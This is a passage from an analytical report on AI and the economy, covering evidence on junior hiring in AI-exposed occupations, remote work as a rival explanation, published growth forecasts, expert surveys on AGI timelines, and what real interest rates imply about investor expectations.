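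If exposed industries were simply shrinking, older workers would lose jobs too, but they show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

The gap is large for the workers it affects but small for the economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022. The shortfall is therefore at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, too little to cause a slump in demand. AI could plausibly have caused a shortfall of this size. Workers say AI saves 2.2% of working hours, and firms would have had to turn only about half of that saving into fewer junior jobs.

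Firms did this by hiring less. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people hand tasks to Claude or work on them with it. In jobs where people mostly hand tasks over, young workers' employment grew much more slowly, and the effect faded with age. In jobs where people mostly work with the AI, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. This is the best evidence in the study that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that split. Still, the tasks people readily hand to Claude may also be ones firms were already sending abroad or cutting.

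The next table shows how the result changes when the economists allow for other differences between occupations. It compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Differences taken into account | Employment gap, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
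| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Education is hard to adjust for. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the data contain few jobs with similar education but different exposure to compare. If graduates' prospects worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller estimates, which adjust for education, are better. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, and if that is why graduates' jobs suffered, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is measuring. Exposed jobs that need no degree also lost young workers, so education can't be the whole explanation.

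The trend before ChatGPT is another problem. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points. About 13 of those reversed the pandemic boom, which had ended by November 2022. The other 17 left young workers below their 2018 and 2019 position, which a simple return to normal would not have done.

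The evidence does not support applying the 19% figure to the whole country. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial firms, at 21 and 23 points, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are also larger than average, and the young people they did not hire may have found work at smaller firms.

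### Remote work as the rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that many studies wrongly attribute an effect of working from home to AI. Supervising and training a beginner is harder at a distance, so a firm that goes remote gains less from hiring one. The jobs people can do at home are largely the jobs AI can help with. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers are near the top of both and janitors near the bottom.

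One study used 243 million hires, taken from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Analysed separately, AI exposure and remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires when comparing occupations two standard deviations apart. That is equivalent to about one in 20 hires of financial analysts switching from a junior to a senior person, compared with carpenters. When both are included in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

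A weakness of such studies is that exposure measures what could happen in an occupation, not what its employers did. Lambert and Schindler therefore also looked at firms and regions that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022, and found that these later hired fewer juniors than similar ones that had not. This makes a good case that remote work matters, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show AI is unimportant, because their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

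The two studies still disagree about how much of the fall in junior hiring AI explains after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to their own payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data. One study identifies juniors by role and the other by age, and online résumés may miss people who appear in payroll records.

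The timing favours remote work as the first cause of the relative decline in junior hiring. The decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, as the Harvard economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. The New York Fed found that AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But ChatGPT could still have added to the decline, and the gap in the payroll data kept widening into 2026. Deming suggests that remote work opened the way for this by breaking junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which are easier to give to a machine. If he is right, an estimate that holds remote work constant leaves out some of AI's effect.

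The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) objects that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs. That suggests a general weakness in hiring, which hurts people entering work most. Weak hiring explains why all young people have had trouble, but not why their employment fell in exposed occupations and grew in others. Remote work and weak hiring probably account for much of the early decline, and AI for some of the widening of the gap since 2025, but no study has yet measured how much each contributed.

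### Pay, layoffs and other countries

If firms want fewer junior workers, starting pay should eventually fall. Lambert and Schindler cite Azar and colleagues, who found that average wages fell by 4.5% in firms exposed to AI, and junior starting wages by 6.3%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between exposure and young workers' starting pay, although their records leave out bonuses. The economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm from AI exposure, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026). These studies can't all be right about AI and pay. The one that links AI to lower pay relies on exposure, the kind of measure most easily confused with remote work.

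Layoff data show little sign of mass displacement. Employers laid off about 1.6 million people in September 2026, little changed from August. The main exception is in California, where Hyman and colleagues found signs in unemployment insurance claims that graduates in exposed jobs were losing work at higher rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who cite the study, call the evidence suggestive.

The most direct study outside the United States is from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records, so they could compare users with non-users instead of relying on exposure. They found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, but that was before capable AI agents were available. In Britain, Teeselink found that highly exposed firms reduced employment, mostly in junior positions. The junior share of hires fell in all four countries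 Lambert and Schindler studied, so purely American causes, such as tariffs or immigration policy, are unlikely to explain most of the decline.

### How long a lag could hide a slump

The national figures best fit AI spreading slowly through the economy, though it has probably displaced workers in one group, young office workers. A larger change could still be under way, because when firms cut hiring instead of staff, it doesn't show up in layoffs or benefit claims.

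American employers hired 5.4 million people in September. If they had hired 1% fewer, job growth would have been 54,000 lower, a smaller change than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' later revision of 57,000 to that month's figure. If losses continued at this rate for a year and nobody found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. The rate fell by 0.5 points last year for reasons that had little to do with AI, so displacement of this size could stay hidden for about a year.

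A crisis like the one Citrini Research describes would be clear within two or three months of starting, even without a payroll study. For unemployment to rise from 4% to 10.2% by June 2028, about 10.5 million more people would have to be out of work within 19 months, or 550,000 a month.

Weak demand could stay hidden for longer than job losses, because in Fornaro and Wolf's full-employment simulation demand falls short only after the investment boom ends. In 2026 the United States had an investment boom, rising interest rates and a record low labour share. This fits the early stage of the simulation, but an ordinary inflationary boom would look much the same. Consumer spending won't be a good test of the predicted shortfall until data centre construction slows.

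## What experts, executives and markets expect

Published forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from almost no extra growth to an economy that doubles every year. Averaging them would be a mistake, because some are predictions, some are outputs of models that their own builders doubt, and several share the same inputs. Bond prices provide separate evidence, because they reflect the expectations of investors who lose money if they are wrong.

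### Growth forecasts side by side

The highest growth forecasts come from people in or close to AI companies, and Moll and Imas quote several. Dario Amodei says AI could push growth to 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "Situational Awareness" that the decade ahead could bring growth of 30% a year "and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

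Economists' published estimates are far lower. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates from 2023 to 2025, and 12 of them put AI's contribution to annual growth below three percentage points. The table compares some of these with the other forecasts. Its first five rows show how much AI would add to normal growth, and the rest show total growth.

| Forecaster | Growth per year |
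|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | +0.15 points |
| International Monetary Fund, for Europe | +0.2 points |
| OECD, for countries such as the United States | +0.4 to 1.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs | +1.5 points |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4 to 5% |
| Amodei | 10 to 15% |
| Korinek and Suh, if machines can do all work within 20 years | about 18% |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more |
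| Douglas | 100% |

The low forecasts agree partly because they use the same numbers. Acemoglu assumed that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that the saving would be 27% of labour costs. Multiplying the three gives 1.2% of labour costs, or about 0.7% of all costs, over the decade. The IMF's forecast for Europe uses 19.9%, 23% and 27%. The Penn Wharton forecast also uses the 23%, and a European Central Bank forecast for the euro area follows Acemoglu's method, so the four are closer to a single estimate than to independent ones. If firms automated every exposed task instead of 23% of them, Acemoglu's figure would rise to about 3% over ten years, still only 0.3 points a year. Reaching Amodei's range would take many more exposed tasks, or gains that feed back into research and investment.

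Some of the high numbers are results of a model's assumptions, not forecasts. A model from Epoch AI gives growth of 30% a year by 2035 under its default settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he doesn't expect that for the United States. Korinek and Suh get their 18% by assuming that machines come to do everything, and wages in that scenario fall by about 85%.

### Economists who expect better AI and ordinary growth

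The most detailed survey of economists on these questions is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the probabilities of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches their current cost and reliability.

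On average, the economists assigned a 14% probability to the rapid scenario, 47% to the moderate one and 39% to the slow one. Their median forecast was still for growth of 2.5% a year to 2030, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%.

| Median forecast of annual growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| To 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
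| Late 2040s, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

An economist who became certain of the rapid scenario would therefore raise the forecast only from about 2.5% to 3.3%. This group differs from Amodei mostly over what very capable AI would do to an economy. Karger and colleagues broke down the disagreement among their own respondents and found that, for long-run outcomes, it also came mainly from the expected effects of such AI. Cunningham had argued that forecasters differ mainly over whether it will arrive. The method used by Karger and colleagues suits the question better because all their respondents considered the same hypothetical AI, whereas published models differ in many ways at once.

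The economists expected modest growth mainly because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips. These are good reasons to expect modest growth by 2030, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s, when firms would have had nearly 20 years to adopt machines that outperform people at most tasks. Growth of 3.5% at that point requires very tight bottlenecks or strict limits on use. The economists were unsure, and their median range for that period was 1 to 7%.

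Survey respondents were gloomier about work than about growth. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults who have or seek a job falls from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI accounting for about ten million of the lost workers. Unemployment, which leaves out people who have stopped looking, reaches only about 6%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey. Amodei warned in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within five years.

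Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey, so the respondents are self-selected, although the economists' answers are weighted to correct for experience and region. The survey also closed before American firms' use of AI sped up in spring 2026.

### When general AI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In spring 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039,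 while superforecasters expect it in 2047.

The date is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The definition of AGI is also demanding. An AI that outperformed professionals in nine out of ten occupations would not meet it, but would still change the labour market enormously.

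One of the panel's shorter-term forecasts, already close to being tested, concerned METR's measure of the longest software task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Experts gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. Even if the figure doubled only once a year from May, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

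The panel's forecasts have moved in the direction that would correct this error. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. But underestimating progress on a benchmark by a year or two doesn't mean that the 2050 forecast for AGI is wrong by the same proportion, because the benchmark covers software tasks and the AGI question includes every kind of office work.

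### METR's pilot, a year on

The forecast most relevant to recursive self-improvement comes from a small pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute. It measured AI progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Doubling the computing power and halving the amount needed for the same result increases effective compute fourfold. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from 2018 through 2023. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

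If growth in computing power doesn't speed up, methods have to improve more than three times as fast to triple the overall pace. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, or a millionfold in six years, with computing power supplying a factor of four each year and better methods the other 2.5. To qualify as a tripling, effective compute would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years. Both groups thought that growth in computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. If it stayed at fourfold a year, methods would have to improve 250-fold a year, which on a logarithmic scale is six times as fast as before.

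The closest observation since then is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. That figure covers one company and is measured in points on a benchmark index, while the pilot's question relies on a hypothetical panel's judgment of models' economic value. The comparison periods also differ. If index points rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration, a doubling of the pace on one measure is a doubling on the other, but that would still fall short of the threshold. The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027, so if the pace stayed at twice the old one through 2027, it would have to reach four times the old one in 2028.

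A doubling so soon after the survey makes the superforecasters' 8% look too low, though the event still looks unlikely. If AI did better than people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the experts' median forecast would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended questions this year fell far short of that, producing papers that earned clear rejections.

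Experts and superforecasters differed far more about the consequences. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, and assuming a threefold acceleration did not close the gap. One group had eight people and the other had ten, so replacing a couple of participants could have changed any of these medians.

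### The interest-rate test

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and firms that expect a boom want to borrow for new machines. Both push up real interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to infer what investors expect from AI. In the simplest version,

*r* = *ρ* + *g* / *σ*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* the growth rate of consumption, *ρ* people's impatience and *σ* their willingness to shift spending from one year to another. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, consumption growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Fear of extinction works in the same direction, since nobody saves for a future they don't expect to see. Share prices are a worse guide, because faster growth raises future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less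 today.

Real rates are far below such levels. The US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973% on 20 August 2026, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). That was the highest yield at such an auction since 2001. The 30-year real rate was as low as −0.44% in November 2021, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026). Tipswatch attributes this year's rise mostly to an inflation shock. Ten-year inflation-protected bonds sold at a real yield of 2.50% in late July, according to Real Investment Advice (2026). Together the two yields imply a real rate of roughly 3.2% for the twenty years from 2036, so bond prices show no sign of a boom starting in the 2030s.

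The test is weaker, though, when investors think explosive growth is possible but not certain. A bond's price depends most on the futures in which people are poor and value the payment highly, so a small chance that everyone becomes very rich hardly affects it. The table applies the formula's logic to a 30-year bond, using invented numbers. In the explosive case, growth is normal for ten years and then 10% a year for twenty.

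| Chance of explosive growth | Real yield if normal growth is 2% | Real yield if normal growth is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

A 3% yield therefore rules out investors being almost certain of a boom, but the probability it implies depends on what the yield would be without AI. That probability is zero in the middle column and about 30% in the last. Nobody knows which column applies, partly because inflation and government borrowing also move yields.

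In theory, transformative AI might not raise interest rates. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that if AI brings much better goods, just as televisions improved while getting cheaper, a dollar may buy more satisfaction later than now. People would then save more, which would lower rates. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could have this effect, and that greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also left open the possibility that markets are underestimating AI. An investor who agreed could bet on rising rates, but might have to wait years for other investors to reach the same view.

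Investors seem to react to AI news, but in the opposite direction to the one the simple formula predicts. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026). Long-term Treasury yields fell around these releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points.

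Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations that their data can't separate. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save most of them, the same shift in income that leaves too little spending in Fornaro and Wolf's model. Or, as *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues from work with Howard Kung and James Paron, faster productivity growth improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields moved the other way after the release of models that anyone can download, which is a further puzzle. Some of the falls must also have reversed or been offset by other forces, because thirty falls of a tenth of a percentage point would total three points, yet real yields are at their highest for many years.

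### Who gains, and who has been right

Amodei's company sells AI and was preparing to list its shares this autumn, so a forecast of 10 to 15% growth helps it. His warnings about unemployment are less obviously good for business, though they also advertise a powerful product. Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund based on his views on AI. Academic economists have less money at stake, but a forecast close to the historical trend carries little risk to their reputations. Karger and colleagues paid prizes for the best explanations, so participants could win with a good argument even if their forecast turned out to be wrong.

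Moll and Imas mention motivated reasoning but think high forecasts come mainly from people extrapolating from their own surroundings. A programmer whose work has changed completely in a year may assume that hospitals will soon change as much. The same bias could affect economists, whose institutions change slowly.

Track records are more useful than motives, and they show errors in both directions. Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do on tests. The panel's 80% forecast is one example. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives another, from a forecaster who had expected AI progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025 and now expects it to be a good deal faster. He had assumed that AI could handle easily checked software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but the ratio now looks like 20.

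Forecasts of AI's practical effects, by contrast, have been too optimistic. Economists expected AI to speed up the programmers in METR's first trial, but it slowed them down. In 2023, American firms overestimated how quickly their use of AI would grow. This favours the combination that Karger's economists chose, fast progress in AI and slow change in the economy, at least for the next few years. But such overestimates may be disappearing, since firms' use of AI slightly exceeded their late-2025 forecast.
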